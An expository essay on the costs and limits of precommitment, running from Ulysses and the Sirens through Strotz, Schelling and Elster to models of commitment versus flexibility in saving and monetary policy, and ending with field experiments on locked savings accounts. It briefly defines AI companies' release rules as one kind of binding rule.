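# The costs and limits of precommitment: rigid rules, unforeseen situations and binding other people

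## How self-binding was first explained

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to remove, delay or penalise an option that one expects to choose wrongly later. For example, a smoker might stop keeping cigarettes in the house, or a drinker might hand the car keys to a friend before a party. The device is whatever does the binding, such as a rope, a penalty, a delay, a law or another person. The alternative is discretion, which leaves the choice to whoever decides at the time. Economists and philosophers began to build a theory of precommitment in the 1950s, and for about twenty-five years they mostly wanted to show that binding oneself can be rational.

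That takes some showing, because an extra option ought never to hurt. Suppose a person picks the best item from a set A, and someone then adds further items to make a larger set B. Everything in A is still there, so the best item in B is at least as good as the best item in A:

max over B of u(x) ≥ max over A of u(x)

Here u(x) is the value the person places on item x. Anyone who dislikes the new items can ignore them. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (2000) granted that most of life works this way. He observed that people would rather have more money, more jobs to choose from and earlier rewards. Why, then, would anyone pay to lose an option?

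The inequality holds only if the person who chooses from the set has the same preferences as the person who judges the result, and if nobody else behaves differently because of what the set contains. In the mid-1950s two American economists each dropped one of these assumptions.

### The ropes, the wax and the order

Nearly every writer on self-binding starts with a story from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, told here from A. T. Murray's 1919 translation. Ulysses, whom the Greeks called Odysseus, has to sail past the Sirens. Their song draws every sailor who hears it to their meadow, where the bones of earlier victims lie in a heap. The goddess Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him upright to the mast, hand and foot, and add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

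Ulysses passes this on to the crew as though Circe had told him to listen. He also says they must all know the danger so that they can escape or die together. The Dickinson College Commentaries, a series of annotated classical texts, find this show of team spirit slightly hollow and compare the episode with others in which Ulysses' curiosity puts the crew at risk.

Near the island the wind drops and the men row. The Sirens promise Ulysses knowledge of all that happened at Troy and all that happens on earth. He wants to go to them, and since nobody can hear him, he signals with his eyebrows for the crew to untie him. Two crewmen, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take the wax out of their ears and release him.

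The ropes let Ulysses hear the song and live, whereas wax in his own ears would have kept him from hearing it. He needed them only until the danger passed. The plan also depended on the crew, who had to follow his earlier order and disregard his later one. Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust (*Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc 2026). In the poem this is easy, because the earlier Ulysses has told them exactly what the later one will want. A few lines further on, Ulysses ignores an instruction that nothing bound him to obey. Circe had also told him not to put on armour against Scylla, a six-headed monster on the next stretch of the voyage, but he armed himself anyway.

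### Plans that later selves abandon

Robert Strotz used Ulysses' order to his crew as an epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which applied the problem to ordinary spending. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some years and makes the best possible plan today, but may reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the person will generally not keep to the plan, even if his tastes and income turn out exactly as expected.

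The trouble comes from the way people weigh the future. Someone may care about champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, in which case the weight stays the same as the day approaches. Or the weight may depend on how far off the day is, in which case it changes with every day that passes. Strotz wrote the value of a plan, seen from date τ, as the sum over all dates t of

λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t)

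where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives, and λ is the weight for distance from the present. As τ moves forward, the whole weighting curve slides along with it. Strotz proved that the original plan survives this only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting at one constant rate. A person who does that gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956, and so confirms in 1957 the split chosen the year before. With a curve of any other shape, the later self will usually want a different split.

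Strotz suspected that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue whatever is close in time, which economists now call present bias. In a simple model of it, the present gets a weight of 1 and every later date gets a weight of β, which is 1 when there is no bias and falls as the bias grows.

A person with β = 0.6 can have a reward worth 10 on day 10 or one worth 15 on day 11. On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so they count as 6 and 9, and the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and counts as the full 10, while the larger still counts as 9, so the person takes the smaller one. This reversal happens whenever β is below the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger, which here is two-thirds. With β at 0.7, the person would wait without any help.

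On day 0 this person would give up any amount less than 3, the difference between 9 and 6, to make the early reward unavailable. An immediate fine of slightly more than 1 for taking the early reward would also work, because the person would then prefer to wait even on day 10 and would never pay the fine.

Experimenters have found reversals of this kind. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, people prefer the earlier reward when it is immediate and the later one when both are delayed. Gul and Pesendorfer explain this pattern with a model of self-control in which preferences stay consistent over time, so the pattern alone does not prove that Strotz's explanation is right.

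Strotz used the word spendthrifts for people who keep making plans and dropping them without ever noticing the pattern. Someone who does notice can either precommit or do what Strotz called consistent planning, which means giving up on the ideal plan and choosing the best one that their later selves will actually carry out. His examples of precommitment were everyday ones, such as joining a Christmas Club, a savings scheme with returns too low to justify it as an investment. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least for a moment, since otherwise there would have been no point in making them.

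Strotz thought of a person over time as a series of different individuals, like brothers who take turns running a family estate, and he saw no neutral standpoint from which to decide whose preferences should prevail. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's decisions about dates that are not close, such as a savings plan that starts in a couple of years. Applied to Pelc's question, that means believing the Ulysses who is still far from the island. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the earlier self, though free of the temptation, also knows less about the circumstances.

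### Binding oneself to move an opponent

The other assumption, that nobody else reacts to one's options, fails in bargaining. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" is useless if the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. At $17,000, for example, he would pay $22,000 in total. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

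Threats work in a similar way. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents does not want to strike, either before or after the employer refuses. It gains by binding itself to strike because the threat can make the employer give in, and then the union need not carry it out. Thomas Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea from reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, not the book itself, and that five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then kept giving him examples.

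Schelling acknowledged that such commitments can fail. The seller can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to cancel it, and the holder has reason to accept because a sale at $16,000 would bring him nothing. Betting with many people would make this harder. Both sides may also commit themselves. If two people bargain by letter and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions and no sale takes place.

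The house buyer has no weakness of will. He would choose well at every date, and he wants to change the seller's behaviour. His bet works only if the seller knows about it, whereas Ulysses' ropes would have held with nobody watching. If the seller never hears of the bet, it merely exposes the buyer to a loss of $5,000. Ulysses also expects to strain against the ropes, while the buyer hopes never to pay the penalty. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, called Ulysses' kind of precommitment non-strategic and the buyer's strategic. One act can serve both purposes, so it is easy to mistake a move against a rival for a solution to a problem of self-control.

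### Elster's definition

Strotz had shown why a rational person might want to be bound, but had not said exactly what counts as binding. Elster tried to define it with five conditions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The book treats Ulysses as someone who is less than fully rational, knows it, and achieves indirectly what a perfectly rational person would achieve directly.

1. The person carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that he or she will carry out another decision later. The purpose matters. Someone who stops buying cigarettes so as to smoke less has bound himself; someone who leaves the packet at home by accident has not.
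2. If the act changes the options available later, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one. This rules out ordinary saving and investment, where people give something up now in order to have more to choose from later.
3. The act must set up some causal process in the outside world. A private resolution does not qualify, however firm.
4. The act must meet less resistance now than the later decision would have met without it. A smoker who needs as much willpower to start a training regime as to quit smoking gains nothing by training first.
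5. The person must do something, as opposed to leaving something undone. That people stay in a situation is poor evidence that they would have chosen to enter it.

Ulysses meets every condition, but the third is open to dispute because it limits the concept to causal precommitment, which works by making an act impossible or more burdensome. In *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), the philosopher Bruno Verbeek describes an office worker called Ulysses who must walk past a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. On Elster's account, he needs a device, such as a different route. Verbeek replies that the decision to go home can itself bind him. It gives him a reason to keep walking and removes the bar from consideration, particularly if he has grounds to distrust his judgment at the door. This argument is persuasive for someone whose preferences will shift while his reason stays intact.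 It is much less persuasive for someone who will lose control, and Verbeek accepts that a decision alone doesn't explain how a weak-willed Ulysses gets home.

Elster extended the idea from smokers to electorates. If voters could recall their representatives at any moment, policy would change abruptly and often, so one could see periodic elections as the electorate's way of binding itself against its own impulses. Elster also discussed the economist Assar Lindbeck's proposal to hold elections at random intervals, which would stop politicians from packing all the unpopular measures into the start of a term.

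Constitutions also seemed to be a form of self-binding. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses because they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law, and Elster quotes him at length in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Elster already saw a difficulty in 1979, because every generation would like to bind its successors and be free of its predecessors. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he wrote that he had come to doubt that constitutions are mainly self-binding.

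### Reasons and devices

*Ulysses Unbound* replaced the single definition with two lists. Elster explained that the main idea was to separate people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use to do it.

*Ulysses Revisited*, the book's first chapter, explains self-binding by passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency. Passion is the oldest explanation. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote of people who turn rash when drunk and so tell their servants beforehand to take them away from the party. Verbeek's office worker illustrates preference change, because by the time he reaches the bar he will calmly and sincerely prefer a beer. Time-inconsistency means that a person makes a plan and later has reason to depart from it, although nothing unexpected has happened. One kind comes from the way people discount the future, as with the reward of 10 that beats the reward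 of 15 on day 10. The other comes from dealings with opponents. For example, a union that has threatened a ruinous strike has every reason to back down once the threat has failed.

These devices change a person's options or limit what the person knows about them. Ulysses' ropes removed an option, while Schelling's bet left the higher price available but made paying it more expensive. A gentler device is delay, as when a saver picks an account that requires a month's notice for withdrawals, so that a sudden urge to spend has time to pass. People can also bind themselves by avoiding information. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that opponents and neutrals had written to his rival Pompey, and burned them because he preferred not to learn what might make him angry.

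Anger appears on both lists. People bind themselves against it, and they also, as Elster noted, work themselves into it to get their way.

### What the early theory left open

A release rule is an AI company's advance statement of what must be true before it trains or deploys a model. It typically names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and the precautions the company must take once a model reaches it.

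To judge a rule like that, or a constitution or a savings plan, we need to know what people lose by following it, which situations it does not cover and whom it binds. The early theorists said little about any of these. Strotz left uncertainty out of his model to keep the analysis clear, then named it as the reason people do not precommit more often. They cannot be sure of their future tastes or opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. He thought this "of overwhelming importance" but did not weigh it against the gain from binding. Economists modelled that trade-off only later.

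Ulysses's rule covered only the danger that Circe had described. She had told him where it lay, how it would work and when it would be over. If he had spotted a reef from the mast, he could only have moved his eyebrows to warn the crew, who had orders to tie him tighter if he asked to be released.

Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast and got to hear the Sirens' song. Elster later stressed that he also put wax in the ears of all his rowers.

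## What a fixed rule costs when needs vary

The rigidity cost of a rule is what people lose when it forbids the act that would have been best. In the early models of self-binding, this loss was zero. Someone who plans on day 0 to wait for the reward of 15 already knows everything that will matter on day 10, so he loses nothing by removing every other option.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, model a task as a network of steps, in which a person collects rewards on the way from start to finish. In some networks, a person who has a present bias and foresees it collects only a tiny fraction of the best possible total, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Deleting a small, well-chosen share of the steps at the outset makes the worst case exponentially better. Because nothing unexpected happens in these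 networks, one could keep deleting steps until only the best path was left.

Someone who fixes each month's spending a year ahead cannot replace a boiler that breaks in March, so few people would want to run a household that way. People who remove an option in advance can't tell whether they are preventing a mistake or ruling out the right choice, because they may later learn something they don't know yet.

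### Why people keep options open and why they close them

A person who books a restaurant for next week may not know yet whether she will want fish or meat. Suppose she is equally likely to want either, and that the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is then worth 7 to her on average, while one that serves both is worth 10. If she knew in advance which dish she would want, a restaurant that serves both would be worth no more to her than one that serves only that dish.

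Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose among menus in this way. They never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that such people behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu A is then a sum over possible future moods s:

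V(A) = Σ p(s) · max over A of u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability of mood s and u(x, s) is the value of item x in that mood.

The opposite wish, for a shorter menu, is the subject of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. Their example is a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. They gave a menu the value

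U(A) = max over A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over A of v(y)

where u is her ranking in the morning and v is the strength of the craving. Let the vegetarian dish have u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 1 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 1. With both on the menu she still orders the vegetarian dish, since 5 is more than 4, but resisting the hamburger costs her 3 and leaves her with 2. She would therefore pay to eat at a vegetarian restaurant even though she would order the same thing anywhere. Strotz's question of whose preferences should prevail does not arise, since hers never change.

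The two theories differ on how to rank combined menus. For Kreps, a combined menu can be better than both of its parts. Gul and Pesendorfer assumed that it always ranks between them, an axiom they called Set Betweenness. They acknowledged that people with random temptations might violate it, but set such cases aside to isolate temptation. So neither theory fits a person who expects both temptation and news. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's framework to cover both, which made it possible to ask how many options such a person should keep.

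### A model with temptation and news

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) answered that question for saving in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. A person has resources y, spends c now and keeps k for later, with c + k no greater than y. The person's need to spend now varies with θ, a "taste shock" that averages 1, and a higher θ makes present spending more valuable. A model with income shocks works in much the same way and is mathematically identical for one common form of the utility function.

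The earlier self makes the rule before θ is known and wants the highest average value of

θ · U(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later. The later self knows θ and chooses c and k to maximise

θ · U(c) + β · W(k)

The two selves agree about θ and disagree only about how much weight to give the future. The earlier self decides which combinations of c and k to leave available, and the later self chooses the one it prefers. The earlier self's options range from full discretion, which leaves every combination available, to a completely rigid rule, which leaves only one.

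Only the later self can observe θ. Dividing the later self's formula by β doesn't change its choices, and gives (θ/β) · U(c) + W(k). A biased person with need θ therefore behaves like an unbiased person with the larger need θ/β, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is biased toward the present or has a greater need. For example, if β is two-thirds, a biased person with a need of 0.8 makes the same choices as an unbiased person with a need of 1.2.

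Flexibility has to be weighed against commitment only for needs that a rule can't tie to something an outsider can check. If an outsider could verify θ itself, the rule could set one amount for a need of 0.8 and another for a need of 1.2, and the later self would have nothing to decide. A savings plan that releases money against a hospital bill comes close to this, and it gives up no discipline because wanting the money isn't enough to get it.

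Amador and colleagues also excluded insurance, so the rule cannot transfer resources from people who turn out to need little to people who need more. It can only remove options, as a locked savings account does.

### An example with two needs

Let U and W both be the natural logarithm, let resources be 100, and let θ be 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The ideal spending now, judged by the earlier self, is 100 · θ/(1 + θ), which is 44.4 when the need is low and 54.5 when it is high. Under full discretion, the later self spends 100 · θ/(θ + β), which is more than the ideal if β is below 1.

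The earlier self could offer just the two ideal combinations. A later self with a high need would take the larger amount, as intended. One with a low need might take it too, and will settle for 44.4 only if

0.8 · ln 44.4 + β · ln 55.6 ≥ 0.8 · ln 54.5 + β · ln 45.5

This holds when β is at least about 0.816. With β at 0.9, for example, a person with a low need would spend 47.1 if free to choose any amount. If the only choices are 44.4 and 54.5, the person prefers 44.4 because 54.5 is too far above 47.1. Limiting the choice to these two amounts therefore produces the ideal result whether the need is low or high.

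With a stronger bias, a person with a low need would choose the larger of the two ideal amounts. At β = 0.75 the earlier self does best by offering 46.8 and 56.4, both above the ideal. The smaller amount has to be large enough that a person with a low need will accept it, and the larger one has to be more than that person would want.

Once β falls to 0.667 or lower, keeping the needs apart does more harm than good, so the best rule is a single amount for everyone. The average need is 1, so that amount is 50. At a β of exactly 0.667, the biased person with a need of 0.8 has the same preferences as the unbiased person with a need of 1.2.

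Each arrangement's score, which allows them to be compared, is the amount of money that would give the same average satisfaction under the ideal plan. A person whose arrangement scores 97 is as well off as someone who follows the ideal plan with resources of 97.

| β | Spending under full discretion (low need / high need) | Score of full discretion | Score of a fixed 50 | Best menu | Score of best menu |
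|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57.1 / 66.7 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 50 only | 99.5 |
| 0.75 | 51.6 / 61.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 46.8 or 56.4 | 99.9 |
| 0.9 | 47.1 / 57.1 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 44.4 or 54.5 | 100 |

The fixed amount gives an average satisfaction of 7.824 at every β, because a person who has no choice cannot act on the bias. Full discretion does worse at β = 0.6, with 7.770, and better at β = 0.9, with 7.831. The two are equal when β is about 0.82. The loss from rigidity is about half a unit out of 100 in every row, and only the loss from discretion changes.

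Half a unit is small because the needs in this example are close together. Suppose instead that θ is 0.5 or 1.5. The rigidity cost of spending a fixed 50 rises to 3.3, and full discretion does slightly better than the fixed amount even at β = 0.6. A menu of the two ideal amounts, 33.3 and 60, does better still. The menu works for any β above about 0.575, because a person with a low need would overspend by a lot if they chose 60. So the same bias may justify a rigid rule for someone whose needs hardly vary and a loose one for someone whose needs vary widely.

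Amador and colleagues proved a general result for two needs, and it has the same three ranges. The single amount is best when β is at most the ratio of the low need to the high one. The ideal is fully attainable when β is above some higher threshold, which depends on the utility functions. Between these values, the best menu has two options that both allow too much spending.

### When a savings floor is enough

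People's needs vary widely, and a menu of separate amounts would be clumsy to administer. A minimum-savings rule is simpler. It requires people to save at least a certain amount and lets them do as they like with the rest. Most pension systems have this effect. People could also set their own minimum by putting part of their wealth into an account that stays closed until the second period.

Amador and colleagues proved that if needs have an upper limit, the best menu always includes a binding floor of this kind. Call the largest possible need θ-max. A biased person whose need is above β · θ-max wants to spend more than an unbiased person would want in any circumstances, however urgent. No possible news could justify the request, so nothing is lost by refusing it. The best floor in fact binds some people whose requests could have been honest. Unless it binds everyone, the cutoff need θp satisfies

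θp/β = the average of θ among people whose need is at least θp

This means that everyone who hits the floor gets the amount that would be ideal for the average person in that group.

Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 and utility is still logarithmic. With β at 0.9, the cutoff is 0.98. The rule caps spending at 52.2, so people must save at least 47.8, and about 55 per cent of them hit the limit. The rest choose freely and overspend a little. As the bias grows (β falls), the minimum saving rises and binds more people. At β = 0.8 it binds everyone, and the rule becomes a fixed saving of 50.

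A floor is the whole of the best rule, with free choice above it, if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β) · θ · f(θ)

increases with θ up to the cutoff. Here F(θ) is the share of people whose need is below θ, and f(θ) is the density of people at that need. Roughly speaking, the density must not fall too steeply as needs increase. A one per cent rise in θ may lower it by at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent, which is 11 per cent at β = 0.9 and 3.5 per cent at β = 0.6. Almost any distribution passes when the bias is mild.

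When a rule removes a range of options from the middle of the menu, some people move down to the nearest smaller amount, which is a gain because they were overspending, and others move up to the nearest larger one, which is a loss. If the density of needs falls steeply, far more people are near the bottom of the gap, so removing those options does more good than harm. The example with two needs is an extreme case, since nobody's need lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the best menu had a wide gap.

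When the condition fails, the best rule may include an option that destroys some of a person's resources. If there are three possible levels of need and the middle one is rare, offering this option to people with the middle need can be worthwhile, because the loss keeps people with a low need from choosing it. Destroying resources never helps when there are only two levels of need.

The result about floors depends on needs having an upper limit. Amador and colleagues gave the example of a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people with needs above a given level shrinks as a power of that level and there is no maximum. With β at 0.6, the best rule depends on whether that power is above or below 2.5. If it is 3, extreme needs are rare enough that the best rule leaves no choice at all, while if it is 2, the best rule is full discretion. These two populations could look much alike in an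 ordinary year, so a rule-maker would need to know how common extreme needs are despite having seen few of them. This is a problem even when everyone knows what kind of need may arise, and needs that nobody has thought of raise further problems.

### Commitment without temptation

One can also measure the cost of rigidity by itself, in a model where nobody is tempted. In *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026) model a household that is saving for a planned expense such as college and may also face an emergency. They compare a household that can skip the planned expense with one that has promised to pay it whenever it has the money, for instance by signing a prepaid tuition contract.

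A simplified version of their model shows when a promise to pay for college leaves a household worse off. Suppose college costs 10 now, an emergency will cost 10 later, and in between the household can make one investment that is equally likely to double its money or lose it all. The household gives the emergency a weight of 0.9 and college 0.1. With less than 10 it cannot pay for college anyway, so the promise changes nothing, and with 20 or more it can pay for both. With 12, a household that promised has 2 left after paying for college, which is too little to reach 10 even if the investment succeeds, so it scores 0.1. A household free to skip college covers the emergency instead and scores 0.9. With 16, the household that promised has 6 left and a one-half chance of covering the emergency, so its expected score is 0.55, compared with 0.9 for the household that skips college.

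In Campbell and colleagues' full model, calibrated to American data, the loss from committing is again largest at intermediate wealth. It disappears when the two goals have equal weight, because the household would then choose to pay for college whenever it could. The promise also affects how the household invests before the bill is due. In one case, a household starts with about $36,000, saves for a $124,000 college bill due in 18 years and again gives it a weight of 0.1. If no emergency has occurred by the month before the bill is due, the household's expected share of risky assets is about 30 percentage points higher if it can still decline to pay than if it has promised to pay.

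A person with no self-control problem may still gain from rigidity if it changes how other people behave, as Schelling's house buyer did. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (Burgh, Melo and Shum, 2026) applies this idea to household budgets. Someone who always spends exactly $60 a month on restaurants buys six meals at $10 or five at $12. The restaurant takes in $60 either way, so if meals cost it nothing to make, it gains nothing by raising the price. If the person instead insists on six meals and would pay up to $20 for each, the restaurant has a reason to charge $20. A fixed budget still has the usual drawback of rigidity, because money can sit unspent in one category when there is a better use for it in another. According to Burgh and colleagues, the budget is worthwhile when avoiding the markup is worth more than the lost flexibility. That is most likely where sellers face little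 competition, and the advantage disappears in a competitive market.

### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

Economists have argued about this trade-off longest in the case of central banks. Here too, the reason for binding the policymaker is how other people react. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government with sound goals and correct forecasts can make the best decision at every date and still end up with a bad result. For example, a government may want no houses on a flood plain, but if people build there anyway, its best choice is then to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. A law against building would have prevented both the houses and the expense. Patents are similar because letting everyone copy an existing invention would be most efficient, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

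Kydland and Prescott then applied the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A policymaker who takes expectations as given is therefore tempted to inflate a little more. People expect this, so inflation ends up too high and unemployment is no lower than before. A policymaker who had to keep prices stable would do better. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize names tax rates as another policy with this problem.

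The inflation model contained no shocks, so a rule lost nothing by being rigid, just as in Strotz's model. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) added shocks. He proposed that society appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker lowers average inflation but does too little for employment when a large supply shock hits. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation, whereas an infinite weight would amount to a fixed rule.

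A small numerical model makes the comparison concrete. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. Surprise inflation of π − πᵉ raises output by the same amount, and the government would like to raise output by g. Society's loss in a given year is

π² + (g − (π − πᵉ))²

In nine years out of ten g is 2, and in the tenth, a crisis year, it is 12. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be, but on average they are right.

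Under discretion, people expect inflation of 3. The government chooses 2.5 in normal years and 7.5 in a crisis, and the average loss is 22.5. A rule of zero inflation lowers the average loss to 18 but raises the loss in a crisis year from 112.5 to 144. A central banker like Rogoff's, who weights inflation three times as heavily as society does, lowers the average loss to about 15.6.

### Paying to set the rule aside

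Some rules can also be set aside at a cost in money, reputation or procedure, called the override cost. It is zero under discretion and infinite under a rule that nobody can break. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an arrangement in between. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) describes it as one in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, does not interfere in normal times, and keeps the power to override the banker at a cost. Because that cost is finite but not zero, the government will use or threaten to use the power only when a shock is large.

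Suppose the government in the numerical model can set aside the zero-inflation rule if it accepts a loss of 15. In normal years it would gain too little from doing so, and it keeps the rule. In a crisis it accepts the loss and chooses inflation of 6.3. The average loss, including the 15 accepted in crises, is 15.7, well below the 18 under the unbreakable rule.

The penalty for an override has to be high enough to discourage overrides in normal years. While people expect little inflation, the government would gain only about 3.5 from an override in a normal year, so a penalty of 5 would stop it. But if people came to expect an override every year, expected inflation would rise to 3 and the government would gain 12.5 from the same override. A penalty of 5 would then no longer stop it, and the expectation would prove correct. Any penalty between 12.5 and 72 avoids this and still permits an override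 in a crisis. The range is this wide only because crises in this example are so much worse than normal years. If shocks came in every size, the gain from some overrides would be close to the penalty.

Lohmann's scheme does better because it relies on the threat of an override. Suppose a banker who wants zero inflation knows the government will override whenever doing so gains more than 15. In a crisis the banker raises inflation to 3.4, just enough to keep the gain from an override within that limit. The government doesn't override, so it avoids the penalty for doing so, and the average loss is 14.1. If a court could verify that a crisis had occurred, the best possible rule would set inflation at −0.5 in normal years and 4.5 in a crisis, for an average loss of 13.5. The threat comes close to that result without anyone having to define a crisis.

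| Arrangement | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation in a crisis | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Unbreakable rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Zero-inflation rule, override cost of 15 paid in a crisis | 0 | 6.3 | 15.7 |
| Banker with three times society's weight on inflation | 0.75 | 3.25 | 15.6 |
| Zero-inflation banker under threat of an override costing 15 | 0 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
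| Rule that depends on a verified crisis | −0.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Lohmann proved that her arrangement is better than either a banker who shares society's preferences or a conservative banker whom nobody can override, provided the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override. Mihov and Sibert consider that assumption implausible. They add that people must believe the government will step in during a real emergency and only then, which requires much of the credibility that governments were assumed to lack.

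Some countries have escape clauses, which permit departure from a rule under stated conditions. The government of New Zealand can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert object that nobody can define such conditions precisely. People will disagree about whether circumstances are extreme, and a government that wants a boom can declare that they are. An escape clause with a vague trigger and no penalty for using it therefore leaves the government with almost as much discretion as it would have without a rule.

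### Who sets the override cost

A heavy penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise more believable, but also more harmful if it proves mistaken. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) examined this tradeoff in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, which looks at governments that promise to hold their currency at a given rate. Stronger commitments carry heavier penalties for breaking them, which they see as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. So a weak commitment may reflect a reasonable fear of shocks as well as a lack of resolve.

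The people who would lose from a penalty often control whether it is enforced. The economist Carl Walsh proposed that the government penalise the central bank for inflation above a target and reward it for inflation below. In theory, this removes the bias towards high inflation and leaves the bank free to respond to shocks. But several critics pointed out that the government, which would have to enforce the penalty, itself wants the extra inflation. Mihov and Sibert report that real examples of such contracts are hard to find. Commitments also weaken over time. Canetg (2021) notes that members of monetary policy committees serve limited terms, so later members can overturn what earlier ones promised. He considers full commitment and full discretion equally implausible as descriptions of a central bank.

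Mihov and Sibert proposed a committee that needs neither a trigger nor a penalty. It has two members with overlapping terms, and the public does not know whether a new member is a hawk, who always votes for zero inflation, or a dove, who would like to surprise people with higher inflation. A new dove has reason to vote like a hawk, because a reputation for toughness lowers expected inflation and makes a later surprise more effective. When a large shock arrives, an immediate response is worth more than that reputation, so the dove votes for inflation. The committee therefore keeps inflation at zero after small shocks but allows it after large ones. In their calculations, it does better than both a zero-inflation rule and discretion for a wide range of shocks and mixtures of members. The prospect of losing a reputation for toughness restrains the dove, so no government has to set or enforce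 a penalty. The arrangement works only while the public is unsure which members are hawks.

A cap is simpler. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a central bank with private information about the state of the economy, much as the later self alone knows θ. They found that the best policy for society is to set an upper limit on inflation and let the bank choose freely below it. The limit should be tighter when the temptation to inflate is stronger, and looser when the bank's private information matters more. If the temptation is severe and the information unimportant, the bank should have no discretion. The cap is the counterpart of the savings floor and has the same weakness, because a bank that has reached the limit cannot raise inflation further, however bad the shock.

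More recent work suggests that binding a central bank still brings a large gain, and that the pressure on the rule changes over time. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, places a central bank that cannot commit itself in a standard modern model of the economy. When firms permanently gain market power or distortions in the labour market worsen, long-run inflation rises, and inflation overshoots its new level before slowly coming down to it. Welfare is much lower than under inflation targeting. In this model the bank's temptation to inflate depends on the structure of the economy, so an override cost that was high enough when the government chose it may later be too low.

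## Field experiments on commitments that go wrong

A penalty works only if it outweighs the temptation, so somebody has to judge in advance how strong the temptation will be. A government makes this judgment about a central bank when it sets an override cost, and people make it about themselves when they sign up for a commitment device. Economists have run field experiments to test how well people judge their own temptation. Some people choose a device too weak to hold them to their plan, some stay bound to a plan that no longer suits them, and some pay for a device they never needed.

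### Locked savings accounts

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an early and encouraging experiment at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers offered a new savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Each client picked a date or a target amount and could not withdraw money before reaching it. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the main difference was the restriction on withdrawals.

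After a year, people assigned to be offered the locked account had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had. That was 81 per cent of what they had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise and only just meets the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Ashraf and colleagues also had bank staff visit a third group to encourage saving in existing accounts, and the locked-account group's average gain over that group could be due to chance. The result is more favourable on a measure that gives less weight to a few large savers. People in the locked-account group were about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to have increased their savings at all.

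The people who wanted the locked account were partly those Strotz would have predicted. Women who were impatient about immediate rewards but patient about distant ones were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open it. The difference among men was small and could be due to chance.

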